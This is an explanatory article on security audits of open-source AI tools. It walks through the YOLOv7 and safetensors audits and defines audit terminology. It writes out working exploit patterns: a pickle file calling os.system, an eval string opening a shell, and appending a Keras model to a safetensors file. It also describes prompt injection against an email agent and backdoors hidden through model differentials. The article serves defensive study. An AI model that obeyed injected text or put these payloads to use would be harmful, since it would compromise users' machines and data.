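# Security audits of open-source AI tools: methods, findings and limits

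## What a security audit is and what an AI tool consists of

A security audit is a time-limited examination of a system's design and code by people outside the project. Software audits are usually done by engineers from a specialist consultancy, who read the source code, run the program and try to break it. Their written report lists each problem as a numbered finding, with a rating and advice on how to fix it. Consultancies size and price this work in engineer-weeks, so two engineers working for three weeks count as six engineer-weeks. Open-source AI tools are programs for building, storing, running or talking to machine-learning models, with source code that anyone may read and reuse.

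The word "audit" also has an older and stricter sense. The *security audit* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a definition from a 1994 international standard, in which an audit is an independent review of a system's records and activities to check that its controls are adequate and that the organisation follows its own security policy. Montazery (2022), who manages the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a US charity that arranges audits, uses the word more loosely in *When Policy meets Execution*. He describes a joint effort in which outside experts and a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, analyse risks, build testing tools, and find and fix flaws. Audits of open-source AI tools mostly follow OSTIF's sense. A small project seldom has a written security policy to comply with, so the auditor must first work out what the program ought to prevent.

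### The vocabulary, on an invented program

Suppose a botanist writes Leafbox, a website where a visitor uploads a photograph of a leaf and a model names the plant. Leafbox first shrinks the photograph by running `resize`, followed by the file's name, on the server's command line. One visitor names her file `leaf.jpg; rm -r photos`. The command line treats a semicolon as a break between two commands, so it shrinks the photograph and then deletes the `photos` folder.

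This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner meant to prevent. The visitor could have put any command after the semicolon, so the flaw gives her remote code execution, the ability to run programs of her choice on someone else's computer from her own. The mistake lies at a trust boundary, a point where a program must check incoming data because the source is not fully trustworthy. Here the boundary is between the visitor's browser and the server, and the program didn't check the file name.

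An auditor rates such a finding by severity, which is the harm an attack would do, and by difficulty, which is how hard the attack would be. The semicolon trick has high severity and low difficulty, so it goes at the top of the repair list. In its service description, *AI/ML Security and Safety*, the consultancy Trail of Bits promises both ratings for every finding, along with an exploit scenario that explains who might attack, how, and to what effect.

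Auditors do much of their searching with two techniques, static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis searches source code for dangerous patterns without running the code. A rule that flags every place where outside text reaches the command line would find the `resize` mistake in seconds, probably along with several harmless lines that a person then has to rule out. Fuzzing runs a program on very many malformed inputs. Suppose Leafbox's image reader reserves memory for the number of pixels declared in a file's header, then copies in however many the file contains. A fuzzer that sends it a million corrupted photographs will quite likely produce a header with a false pixel count, and the reader will crash. Someone must still work out whether an attacker could use the bug to do more than crash the reader, which can take days.

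After the botanist fixes the `resize` line, she can request a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that anyone running an old copy of Leafbox can look up the problem. The identifier itself doesn't show how severe the flaw is, and many audit findings, such as a lack of automated tests, never get one. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers by Ulises Gascón, puts the 2026 total at 88,601 CVEs by 29 October, up 125.3% on the same date in 2025.

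Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on the threat model, a description of what a system handles, who might attack it, how, and to what effect. If the botanist runs Leafbox only on her own laptop, with her own photographs, there is no attacker on the other side of the boundary and the semicolon is not a vulnerability. Gascón writes that Lodash, a JavaScript library, closes around 95% of the reports it receives, many of which include a working demonstration. A demonstration proves that the code misbehaves, but not that anyone the project set out to stop could cause the misbehaviour.

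### How an audit differs from its neighbours

TechTarget's dictionary entry *security audit* distinguishes audits from penetration tests, in which testers attack a running system to see whether they can get in. A tester hired for Leafbox might receive the site's address and one week. She would find the semicolon, reach the stored photographs and have her result, perhaps without ever seeing the image reader's source code. An auditor with the same week would want to read that code too, because auditors aim to cover the agreed parts of the program, even after they find a way in. The distinction isn't strict, since auditors also attack the code they read.

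A red-team exercise imitates a particular adversary, usually attacking a whole organisation, and tests the defenders as well as the software. For example, a team might pose as thieves trying to steal a company's unreleased model, start by sending a forged email to one of its engineers, and see whether anyone raises the alarm. AI developers also use the term more narrowly to mean trying prompts on a chatbot until it answers one it should refuse.

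A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay strangers for the flaws they report. Nobody agrees the scope with them in advance or vouches for their skill. According to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, permanently closed its bug bounty in January 2026 because people were submitting so many poor AI-generated reports. OSTIF argues that bounties waste maintainers' time, whereas an audit team sorts its findings itself. OSTIF has an interest in the comparison, but the curl case supports it for early 2026. Reports have since improved, but the burden on maintainers remains. Poireault cites the team behind the encryption library OpenSSL as saying that its security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about seventy.

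Unlike an audit, certification checks a project against a fixed list and awards a mark. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after much of the software that runs data centres, has asked for both. Under its 2022 rules, as Montazery describes them, a project that wanted the highest maturity level needed both a best-practices badge and an independent audit with published results. A project earns the badge by answering set questions about how it works, and could answer them all correctly and still have a flaw like Leafbox's semicolon in its code. Neither the badge nor the audit report is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

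Unlike a security audit, an evaluation of a model's capabilities measures what the model can do and hardly involves the software around it. Trail of Bits sells this as a separate service, in which it compares a model's skill at attacking and defending computers with that of experts, existing tools and novices who use AI. For example, an evaluator could give a language model a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. A hospital that runs the model could not use that score to judge whether its server exposes patient records to strangers.

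### Who orders an audit, and what follows from it

In the simplest arrangement, the project's owner pays for the audit. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets and maintains many of the tools for using them, hired Trail of Bits to examine Gradio, its kit for building web pages around models, before releasing version 5.0. Trail of Bits' *Application security assessment* (2024) describes close work with the maintainers on fixes that would keep Gradio easy to use, and a check of those fixes before the release. The document is a sales leaflet, but auditors hired by a project's owner can normally put questions to the people who wrote the code. Several organisations can also commission an audit together, as Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the model developer Stability AI did for a library called safetensors, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors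 is safe and ready to become the default*.

The owner and the consultancy then decide whether to publish the report. Hugging Face chose to publish. Trail of Bits advertises that it publishes everything, but in its list of deliverables it promises only to publish findings that apply beyond one client. Owners who pay for an audit have a reason to withhold a report they dislike, so the published audits may well be more favorable than audits overall.

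Many open-source projects have no budget, so outside funds pay for their audits. One such fund is OSTIF, a charity that Derek Zimmer conceived in 2015 in reaction to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that had let attackers read the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. OSTIF says it has raised over $3 million from companies, governments and non-profit bodies, and has seen more than 100 projects audited. It works mostly as a broker. By its own account, it first helps choose which code to examine, then invites vetted firms to bid, mediates when auditors and maintainers disagree over a bug's severity, and publishes the full report with a short synopsis. The Linux Foundation, which pays for some of these audits, agrees the scope with OSTIF and helps pick the winning firm, which is not always the cheapest.

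Scope has a large effect on price. OSTIF describes a project for the Eclipse Foundation, which also hosts open-source software, where a firm quoted $143,000 without guidance on scope. After scoping and competitive bidding, the audit cost $71,000. Part of the saving came from a better price and part may have come from reviewing less code, but OSTIF does not separate the two.

When a fund pays for an audit, the consultancy works with willing maintainers, as it does when the owner pays, and has a firmer promise that the report will be published. However, OSTIF has its reports revised until all parties are happy with the wording. This lets maintainers correct an auditor who has misunderstood how people use the program, but also gives them some influence over how bad the report sounds. *OSTIF Improves Security Posture of Critical Open Source Projects Through OpenSSF Membership* (Montazery, 2025)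 lists slow funding approvals and the lack of multi-year money as the charity's biggest difficulties.

Alpha-Omega, a grant-maker within the Linux Foundation, has much more money. Google and Microsoft started it in February 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, and seven technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, then gave another $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and a sister body to manage (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its grants pay for security engineers and better release tools as well as audits, according to AWS, one of the donors. Alpha-Omega and OSTIF often work together. Alpha-Omega paid for the audit of vLLM, a program that serves language models, with OSTIF as its partner and the German firm X41 D-Sec as the auditor. Woeste (2026), who runs OSTIF's communications, reports that the two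 are now choosing more projects used in AI.

Since May 2026, Alpha-Omega's newest programme has paid for 26 security engineers to work inside 11 open-source communities, where they check incoming reports and help write fixes. This work helps shorten a maintainer's list of problems, whereas an audit adds to it. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* states that the role "is not an audit or enforcement function".

Finally, a consultancy can audit a project without being asked. Open-source code is public, so the firm needs nobody's permission to read it. Trail of Bits' *YOLOv7* (2023), the firm's library entry for its review of a program that finds objects in images, names no client. The auditors work from the code and whatever documentation exists. They can write to the maintainers, who don't have to reply or fix anything. The consultancy decides whether to publish, and the customary practice is coordinated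 disclosure, which means telling the maintainers privately first and going public after a fix or an agreed date. The project's owner has no influence over the scope or wording of an unrequested audit. The audit also advertises the firm, which gives it a reason to choose a famous project.

### The parts of an AI system

A working AI system is mostly ordinary software around one large file of numbers. An audit generally examines one or two parts of the system, so it matters which parts a given report covers.

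The model learns from a **dataset**, which for Leafbox is a collection of labelled photographs. Programmers commonly download such collections with Datasets, a library from Hugging Face. The library takes the newest version unless the programmer names a fixed one. reddotrocket's *Silent Injection* points out that if somebody hijacks the publisher's account, a changed copy reaches every user who hasn't named a fixed version, without warning. If an attacker relabels hemlock as parsley, the model will learn the wrong label, and Leafbox will run normally but give a dangerous answer.

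**Training code** turns the dataset into a model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the model gives the right answers. It is usually built on PyTorch. It runs on costly machines that often hold private data and passwords for other systems. An attacker who controlled the code could steal those or plant a hidden behaviour in every model the machines produce.

Training produces a **model file**, which holds the adjusted numbers. For a long time people saved these files with pickle, Python's standard format for writing objects to disk. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when it is loaded. Safetensors stores only the numbers and a description of their layout, and a supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* called it a de facto standard for distributing models. People open safetensors files from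 strangers because they trust the format, so a serious flaw in the library that reads it would give attackers a way into their machines.

To use the file, a computer needs a **runtime**, the program that loads the numbers and does the arithmetic. llama.cpp is a popular runtime for language models on ordinary laptops. It is written in C and C++, languages in which a wrong length in a file can corrupt memory, as in Leafbox's image reader. A compromised runtime exposes the user's machine and everything the user asks the model.

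An **inference server** lets many people share a model by taking their requests over a network and returning the answers. vLLM is an inference server for language models. It builds on PyTorch, so it can inherit PyTorch's flaws. Such a server may hold the questions of hundreds of customers in memory at once. An intruder could read them, copy the model, or shut down the service.

Visitors usually reach the server through a **web interface**, which a researcher can build with Gradio in a few lines of Python. Trail of Bits reported in 2024 that Gradio was installed over 6 million times a month. Many of its users are researchers with no training in web security, and they put pages on the open internet from machines that hold their own files and passwords. A flaw could expose those files and whatever visitors upload.

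The last part is the **agent**, a language model connected to tools it can act with, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. OpenClaw is a well-known open-source example that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. An attacker who controls an agent can do whatever its user has allowed it to do, and the attack may not need a programming error like the one in Leafbox. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message contains a line saying to forward last month's invoices to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's line in the same stream of text, and it may carry out both. This is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The trust boundary runs through the middle of the model's input, and there is no equivalent there of the botanist's check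 for semicolons.

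## How an audit proceeds: the review of YOLOv7

Trail of Bits examined YOLOv7, a program that finds and labels objects in photographs and video, in the summer of 2023. The name stands for "You Only Look Once", because one neural network detects every object in a single pass. Researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan released the code to accompany a paper, and companies later used it in products. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) explains the method as well as the results, so an outsider can follow the audit from the first list of file types to the final grade.

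Between 30 May and 2 June, two consultants spent what the firm counted as two engineer-weeks building a threat model, which they showed to all their colleagues. From 7 to 16 June, two other consultants spent another two engineer-weeks on the code. They set out to answer eight questions, including whether a malicious dataset or model file could be used against the system and whether the program did its complicated arithmetic correctly.

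### Building the threat model

The first pair read the YOLO papers and the user documentation, then listed every kind of data that enters or leaves the program. YOLOv7 writes trained models in four formats. It reads settings from YAML files, a plain-text format, and starting weights from `.pt` files, the usual format for saved PyTorch models. It also accepts ZIP archives, shell scripts, live streams, images with nine different file extensions and videos with eight. The program must interpret each input, and a stranger may have made it. Shell scripts stand out because they are lists of commands and have little use unless they are run.

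The auditors next identified 23 components, ranging from the public internet to the file that stores image labels between runs. Two of these, third-party libraries and other programs running on the same machine, were out of scope. The auditors considered how an attack on a library might spread into YOLOv7, but did not look for flaws in the library itself.

The auditors then sorted the components into trust zones. A trust zone is a group of components that an auditor treats as equally trustworthy, and a trust boundary is where two zones meet. The main zones were the internet, the network on which people train and run the model, and the YOLO system. The auditors listed eight data flows within and between these zones and, where they had determined it, the authentication each flow used. Images scraped from the web and libraries fetched from public repositories had no authentication. Only file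 system permissions protected configuration files already on the local network.

The list of threat actors has six entries:

- an end user, who can submit pictures to a finished model
- whoever supplies the software libraries
- whoever supplies the images and videos
- a network insider, with access to some machine on the model's network
- a local attacker, with access to the model's own machine
- a malicious contributor, who controls some of YOLOv7's source code

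Finally, the auditors combined the lists into threat scenarios, each describing what an actor does to a component. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, the blog post that announced the results, lists twelve scenarios, but the table in the report has thirteen rows. Six describe a corrupted dataset. In one of these, a web address that once hosted some of the training images expires, an attacker buys it, and the next person to assemble the dataset downloads the attacker's pictures. Three rows describe the takeover of the machine, for example by slipping malicious code into a library. The other four describe attacks on the YOLO programs, such as putting executable code in a configuration file.

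None of the thirteen scenarios includes the end user. One involves a malformed image, but the data supplier is responsible for it. This gap is surprising, because companies may put the program behind a public website. It had little effect on this audit, because the code reviewers examined images from users anyway and found a crash.

### What came from Mozilla and from NIST

Crighton and colleagues say that they drew on two published methods, but do not specify what they took from each. One is Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment, designed as a conversation of about half an hour. The people who run a service list the data it handles, then estimate the harm to reputation, productivity and finances if someone leaks the data, alters it or blocks access to it. Mozilla warns that the exercise is neither an audit nor a full threat model, although either may follow it.

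The other source is SP 800-154, a guide to data-centric threat modelling that NIST issued as a draft in 2016. In its four steps, the analyst describes the system and the data worth protecting, selects the routes of attack, describes the controls on those routes, and analyses the resulting threat model. The analyst follows particular data from place to place instead of applying a general checklist of good practice to the whole system.

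Both methods start with data, and so did the YOLOv7 team. The short timetable and plain-language scenarios resemble Mozilla's method, while the tracing of data across zones is closer to NIST's. However, the team left out Mozilla's estimates of harm and reduced NIST's step on controls to a column about authentication. The scenario table does not show whether an expired web address worried the auditors more than a dishonest contributor. The auditors had no client, so they had no particular business whose losses they could estimate, and Trail of Bits says the model does not describe any specific deployment. A company reusing the table would have to add estimates of harm itself.

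### From scenarios to lines of code

Four engineer-weeks is not enough to read all of YOLOv7 closely, so the second pair used the scenarios to decide what to prioritize. They manually reviewed the six main scripts, which train, test, run and export models, and the code that connects YOLOv7 to Triton, an inference server. Among the utility functions, they concentrated on those that parse configuration files and download datasets, because the scenarios involved both. They skimmed the model code and gave little attention to logging and plotting. They had no time to compare the models with the papers they implement, so the audit does not establish that the models work as the papers describe.

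The choice led to the discovery of two weaknesses in the function `check_dataset`. When a dataset is missing from the disk, this function reads a YAML file for instructions on fetching it. If the instruction begins with `http` and ends with `.zip`, the function downloads and unpacks the archive. Otherwise, it runs the instruction on the command line. An attacker who can edit the YAML file doesn't need the semicolon from the Leafbox example, because the whole entry is a command. The function also doesn't check the size of the archives it downloads, so an attacker could supply a zip bomb, a small file that expands until it fills the disk or halts the program.

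Besides reading the code, the reviewers ran three tools. Semgrep is a static analysis tool, and Trail of Bits maintains its own rules for it, aimed at misuse of PyTorch and similar libraries. CodeQL, from GitHub, turns a program into a database that an auditor can query. PyTorch's trace checker runs the model and compares its outputs before and after a conversion step.

It is hard to say how much the tools contributed, because the auditors give two different accounts. In the summary, they write that scanning tools uncovered multiple security issues. In a more detailed appendix, they credit their Semgrep rules with one numbered finding, the use of pickle files to store models, and credit CodeQL with advice on code quality. If the appendix is right, people found most of the serious problems by reading the code. Much of the advice on code quality concerned tidiness, such as unreachable code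 and unused variables, which a maintainer could now find by running the same tools.

### Twelve findings and their ratings

The report has twelve findings: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. Trail of Bits repeats these figures in its catalogue, though the blog post gives different totals in places.

All five high-severity findings could let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Two involve careless use of the command line, two involve a function called `eval`, and one involves pickle files, whose danger a later section explains. The medium findings are a crash on malformed images and a difference between the tested model and the deployed one. The low ones include an unencrypted link for downloading training images and a check for YouTube addresses that accepts any address containing `youtube.com/`. The informational finding is that the project had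 no automated tests.

Trail of Bits rates a flaw as high severity if it could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences. Medium severity means that user information is at risk or that exploitation could do moderate financial harm, and low severity means that the risk is small. An "informational" finding poses no immediate risk but is relevant to good practice. The firm separately rates how difficult a flaw is to exploit. Difficulty is low when the flaw is well known and an attacker can use or script a public tool, medium when the attacker has to write an exploit or know the system in depth, and high when the attacker needs privileged access, complex technical knowledge or another weakness.

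On that scale, eleven of the twelve findings are rated high difficulty. The exception is a low-severity crash that occurs when someone chooses an invalid image size. Even the missing tests are rated high, which makes little sense for something nobody can exploit directly.

The pickle finding's high difficulty rating is more doubtful. Crighton and colleagues reason that the attacker must first get a malicious file to the victim, and that someone who can do that could probably cause harm in other ways. But Trail of Bits also notes in its blog post that people commonly download model and configuration files from public sites, where an attacker could upload a malicious one. Aqua Security's *CVE-2021-31680* (2023) describes a flaw in a related program, YOLOv5, that lets a crafted YAML file run an attacker's code. The flaw's score under CVSS, the usual public scoring system for vulnerabilities,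 also suggests a lower difficulty. It lists the attack as low in complexity and requiring no privileges, although the victim has to take some action, such as opening the file.

CVSS scores the victim's part in the attack separately, while Trail of Bits covers the whole route to the victim in a single difficulty rating. A factory that writes its own configuration files has good reason to accept the high difficulty rating, but a student who downloads them from strangers should assume that the attack is fairly easy.

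Severity also depends on how the tool is deployed. In one command-line finding, a command can be hidden in the storage location that the user types when starting a training run. This gains the user nothing if they already control the machine. The auditors justify the high rating by imagining a company that offers YOLOv7 to paying customers as a cloud service, where a customer's text reaches the company's server. The rating is sound for that company, but it would mislead a researcher who runs YOLOv7 on their own laptop.

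The low ratings are also inconsistent. The auditors rated the flaw in the YouTube check low because it affects the model only during object detection. They wrote that the same flaw would be more severe during training, since an attacker could poison the training data. The unencrypted link concerns training data but is also rated low. Perhaps this is because the link is in the documentation and an attacker would have to be on the victim's network, but the auditors don't give that explanation.

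### Configuration files that run code

A YOLOv7 configuration file describes a neural network layer by layer. For example, the line `[-1, 1, Conv, [64, 3, 2]]` tells the program to take the output of the previous layer and apply one convolution block with the settings 64, 3 and 2. To find the Python code named `Conv`, the function `parse_model` passes the name to `eval`, which runs a string as Python. This returns the right block for `Conv`, but `eval` will also run any other valid expression put in its place.

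In the auditors' example, the attacker replaces only the settings on one line of the file with the string `__import__('os').system('/bin/sh')`. When the victim starts training with the usual command, the program reaches the altered line and opens a command shell. A real attacker would more likely choose a command that copies the victim's passwords and lets the training continue.

YAML is plain text, so anyone who opened the file in a text editor could spot the malicious string. A related finding was that a saved model can carry its own copy of the configuration, which `train.py` passes to the same function when the user supplies no separate file. An attacker can therefore hide the string inside a `.pt` file, where a reader would not easily see it.

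The auditors advised removing `eval` and building each layer explicitly. For instance, the program could keep a list of permitted layer names and reject everything else. In the blog post, Trail of Bits went further and proposed rewriting the architectures as ordinary Python classes, so that no function would need to interpret the text. It posted the proposal on the project's public issue tracker.

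Other YOLO programs had similar flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-31681* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a flaw in YOLOv3 that, like the one in YOLOv5, lets a crafted YAML file run an attacker's code. Both programs belong to a separate company, Ultralytics, whose current package had its own problem with `eval`. Aikido (2025), a security vendor, reported that Ultralytics fixed it in November 2025 by switching to `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts plain values such as numbers and lists but does not run code. In December, two years after the YOLOv7 report became public, Aikido published a second advisory for the same kind of mistake in versions that included the first fix, so that fix had evidently missed some cases.

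### Model differentials

Another finding involves model conversion and has no counterpart in an ordinary web application. Engineers often convert a model before they deploy it so that it can run without its original Python code. One PyTorch conversion method, called tracing, runs the model once on a sample input, records each operation, and saves the recording in a format called TorchScript.

Tracing goes wrong when the steps a model runs depend on its input. Suppose Leafbox's model brightens any photograph that is too dark before it looks for a leaf. The botanist traces it with a sunny photograph, so the brightening step doesn't run and isn't recorded. Her original model can handle a picture taken at dusk, but the traced version skips the brightening and may name the wrong plant, without any error message. Trail of Bits calls this kind of difference between a model's behaviour in two contexts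 a "model differential".

Crighton and colleagues found several places in the YOLOv7 models where tracing could lose information, including steps that depend on the input. PyTorch normally warns about such places, but YOLOv7 saves and reloads a model before tracing it. The auditors concluded that this order, together with the code's unusual structure, discards the warnings. They then used the trace checker to confirm the problem. Trail of Bits reports generating an input for which the traced and untraced models gave different outputs.

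An accidental differential means that a company may ship a model that behaves differently from the one it tested. An attacker could also create a differential deliberately to hide a backdoor, by publishing a model that misbehaves on certain images only after tracing. A buyer who tested the original model would find nothing wrong. The auditors demonstrated a differential but described the backdoor only as a scenario and did not build one, so a medium rating seems about right.

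The auditors recommended checking the conversion before saving the model, and combining tracing with scripting, which translates the source code itself and so keeps both branches of a conditional. In the long term, they preferred `torch.compile`, a newer PyTorch function that produces fewer differentials.

### Grading the codebase

Besides listing the flaws it finds in a program, Trail of Bits grades how well the developers have prevented problems. The grades are strong, satisfactory, moderate, weak and missing. YOLOv7 did not receive a "strong" in any of the eleven categories.

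| Category | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Weak | Complicated code with poor documentation, no tests and mixed number types |
| Auditing | Satisfactory | Helpful error logs in many places |
| Authentication and access controls | Moderate | Little verification of data and model files from outside |
| Complexity management | Moderate | Clear functions in general, but large and tangled ones in the model code |
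| Configuration | Moderate | Malicious configuration files can run code |
| Cryptography and key management | Moderate | Some downloads over unencrypted connections |
| Data handling | Weak | Very little checking of inputs, and reliance on pickle |
| Documentation | Satisfactory | Papers and full user guides, with gaps in the model code |
| Maintenance | Weak | No code scanning, tests or guidelines for contributors |
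| Memory safety and error handling | Moderate | Mostly Python, with uneven handling of errors |
| Testing and verification | Missing | No test suite |

"Auditing" in this table means the program's own logging of events. Some of the grades look generous. Configuration is graded moderate, even though two high-severity findings stem from how YOLOv7 reads its configuration and the auditors describe the whole category as largely unconsidered. The definitions allow this because they depend on the number of issues that may affect safety (some for "moderate", many for "weak"), not on how severe each issue is. A reader who saw only the grades would therefore underrate the `eval` problem.

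The lack of tests matters most for the future of the code. The project's only check measured how well a trained model detected objects. The program can pass this check and still crash on an empty image, because test sets don't normally include one. Crighton and colleagues thought that unit tests, which try individual functions on good and bad inputs, would have prevented several of the problems they found. They also expected the code to contain more bugs.

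### Silence from the maintainers

Trail of Bits first wrote to the maintainers on 24 May 2023 to say that it planned to review YOLOv7 for internal purposes and to invite them to take part. It repeated the invitation on 9 June. On 10 July it told them that it had several findings to discuss, and on 26 July it sent a formal notice that it would publish on 21 August. The maintainers did not reply. The firm waited until 15 November, almost three months past that date, to release the blog post and file the issues on the project's public page. None of the flaws had a fix by then.

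Public records since then suggest that little has changed. Ecosyste.ms' *WongKinYiu/yolov7*, a page from an index of open-source projects, holds a copy of the README from mid-2024 that still gives the unencrypted links to the training images. The same index records a change to the repository on 19 August 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *WongKinYiu / yolov7*, an entry from mid-2025, shows no later change and lists 1,566 open issues. The index doesn't describe the August change, so it could have been an unannounced fix, but that seems unlikely. Ecosyste.ms' *WongKinYiu / yolov7 issue stats* lists 33 proposed changes from outsiders and contributors, only two of which were merged, and one user opened an issue in 2024 to ask whether anyone still maintained the project.

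The developers' group later published a new official implementation that covers YOLOv7 and YOLOv9. According to Ecosyste.ms' *MultimediaTechLab/YOLO*, its README displays a badge for automated builds and tests, which the old code never had. The badge doesn't show how much the tests cover, and the tests don't help people who still use the old repository. Some people evidently do, since in August 2026 the Ultralytics documentation still included instructions to convert a YOLOv7 model by downloading the old code and running `export.py`, one of the files named in the finding on model differentials.

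### Was the verdict fair?

Crighton and colleagues concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for security-critical uses and for systems that must stay available, such as self-driving cars. Trail of Bits added in the blog post that academic prototypes are not meant to be ready for production, and that it did not intend to criticise the authors or their choices.

The verdict is well supported as advice to companies, because a program that runs code from its configuration files, has no tests and has nobody answering security reports is a poor foundation for a safety system, whatever its authors intended. Trail of Bits advised companies already using YOLOv7 to stop end users from supplying datasets, models, configuration files or any other external input until someone fixed the design. A company whose product labels customers' photographs would have to suspend the product to follow this advice.

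There is less evidence of actual harm. The auditors did not examine any company's installation, and the blog post names only one commercial user, Roboflow, which promotes YOLOv7 to its own customers. The self-driving car is a hypothetical example, and so is part of the case against the Triton code. The auditors warn that a malformed image could halt the inference server, but the functions they quote belong to a command-line client that sends images to the server. The crash would probably stop the client and leave the server running, unless a company had copied those functions into its own service.

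The maturity table would be unfair as a judgment on the developers, because it measures a research release against the standards of commercial software. They gave their code away to support a paper about accuracy and speed, and nobody had paid them to maintain it for strangers. Their failure to answer the consultancy's four messages is harder to excuse, but the tracker had well over a thousand open issues, and the messages may have gone unread. The auditors also asked for a warning against loading files from untrusted sources, which would have taken five minutes to add to the README. That is the one request that seems reasonable to make of any researcher whose prototype becomes popular. The rest of the responsibility lies with the companies that put the code into products, since they had the money and a reason to check it.

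### Other methods and the shared catalogues

In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), David Brauchler of the British consultancy NCC Group proposed a different way to build a threat model, in which auditors treat the AI model itself as an attacker. The auditor diagrams the system, replaces the model with a hostile person who has the same connections, and asks what that person could reach. This suits chatbots and agents, where a stranger's text can steer the model's output. It would have added little to the review of YOLOv7, because YOLOv7 mostly draws boxes around objects and its worst flaws take effect while the program is still loading its files.

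Auditors can also start from shared catalogues. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems and case studies of their use. Its entries on poisoned training data and compromised supply chains match several of the YOLOv7 scenarios. OWASP, a volunteer body best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, publishes similar lists for AI. The 2025 edition of its top ten for language-model applications lists prompt injection first, and OWASP has since issued a separate list for agents. The first version of its AI Testing Guide, also from 2025, is closer to a work plan, with tests grouped under applications, models, infrastructure and data.

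Crighton and colleagues organised their findings by the firm's fourteen general categories, such as access controls and timing, rather than by any of these catalogues. None of the categories is specific to machine learning, so they filed the model differential under "data validation", next to the faulty check for YouTube addresses. A shared catalogue would help readers compare this audit with another firm's, and it might have prompted the threat modellers to include the end user. Auditors would still have had to read `parse_model`, the function that turns a configuration file into a network, to find its call to `eval`.

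## Auditing model files and the programs that load them

One of the high-severity findings in the YOLOv7 audit was its use of pickle files to store models. Many other programs had the same problem, because PyTorch saves models with pickle unless the programmer chooses another format. Auditors have since examined safetensors, the format designed to replace pickle, and the runtimes that read model files on laptops and phones.

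### Why a pickle file can be a program

Pickle has to rebuild almost any Python object, from a list of numbers to a whole neural network, so a pickle file contains a sequence of instructions for building the object. Python's loader carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile that it adds items to and removes items from. Most instructions, such as the one that puts a number on the stack, are harmless.

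Two are dangerous. `GLOBAL` gives the name of a Python module and of something inside it, and the loader imports the module and puts that thing on the stack. `REDUCE` makes the loader take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function, and put the result in their place. By default, the loader doesn't restrict which function this may be. A complete malicious file can be about thirty characters long, as in this example with a harmless command:

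| Content of the file | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `cos`, `system` | `GLOBAL`: fetches the function `system` from the module `os` | function |
| `(` | Marks where the arguments begin | function, mark |
| `S'echo hello'` | Adds a piece of text | function, mark, text |
| `t` | Bundles everything above the mark | function, arguments |
| `R` | `REDUCE`: calls the function with the arguments | result |
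| `.` | Stops and returns the result | empty |

The function `os.system` runs text as a command, so the computer prints "hello" before the program has a model to inspect. An attacker would normally add such instructions to a real model, so that the victim also gets working weights and notices nothing.

A loader can't reject both instructions outright, because legitimate model files need them. An ordinary PyTorch file uses `GLOBAL` to fetch the function that rebuilds a tensor (a grid of numbers) and `REDUCE` to call it. PyTorch instead offers a restricted mode, `weights_only`, in which the loader accepts only functions on a short list. This mode became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025.

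That April, the PyTorch maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run code even in the restricted mode. It affected versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in version 2.6. Programmers who had followed the standard advice to switch the mode on were exposed until they upgraded. The restricted mode is still much safer than the unrestricted one, but it depends on an old and complicated loader enforcing the list everywhere. Scanners that search model files for malicious instructions also offer partial protection, but both researchers and attackers have evaded them.

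### How safetensors avoids the problem

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header comes next, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The rest of the file is the raw numbers, one tensor after another.

If Leafbox's model had a single small tensor, its header could be `{"leaf": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}`. This describes a tensor called `leaf` with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the six numbers fill the data from offset 0 to offset 24. The program reading the file checks that the sizes agree, then returns those bytes.

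This layout has no equivalent of `GLOBAL` or `REDUCE`. If an attacker wrote `os.system` in the header, the loader would treat it as the name of a tensor. However, the file doesn't describe how the layers of the network fit together, so the user still needs separate code for that and has to trust it. The auditors concentrated on how the loader handled the header length, shapes and offsets, which an untrusted person may have chosen.

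### The safetensors audit of 2023

Two Trail of Bits consultants examined the Safetensors library from 20 to 24 March 2023, spending two person-weeks in total. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined.

Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, a language that checks each buffer access and halts the program if the access falls outside the buffer. The auditors graded the library's memory safety strong, but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation weak.

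The most important finding was that anyone could add bytes to the end of a valid file and the library would still accept it. The library checked that each tensor began where the previous one ended, but it never compared the end of the last tensor with the end of the file.

An attacker could use this to put two models in one file. A ZIP reader looks for the table of contents near the end of the file, so a ZIP archive can have other data in front of it. Keras, another machine-learning library, uses ZIP archives as its native format. The attacker appends a Keras model to a safetensors model and publishes the result. Programs that expect safetensors load the first model, while programs that expect Keras load the second. If a company's testing tool uses one reader and its product uses the other, the company could approve a model that recognises hemlock and deploy one that labels it as parsley.

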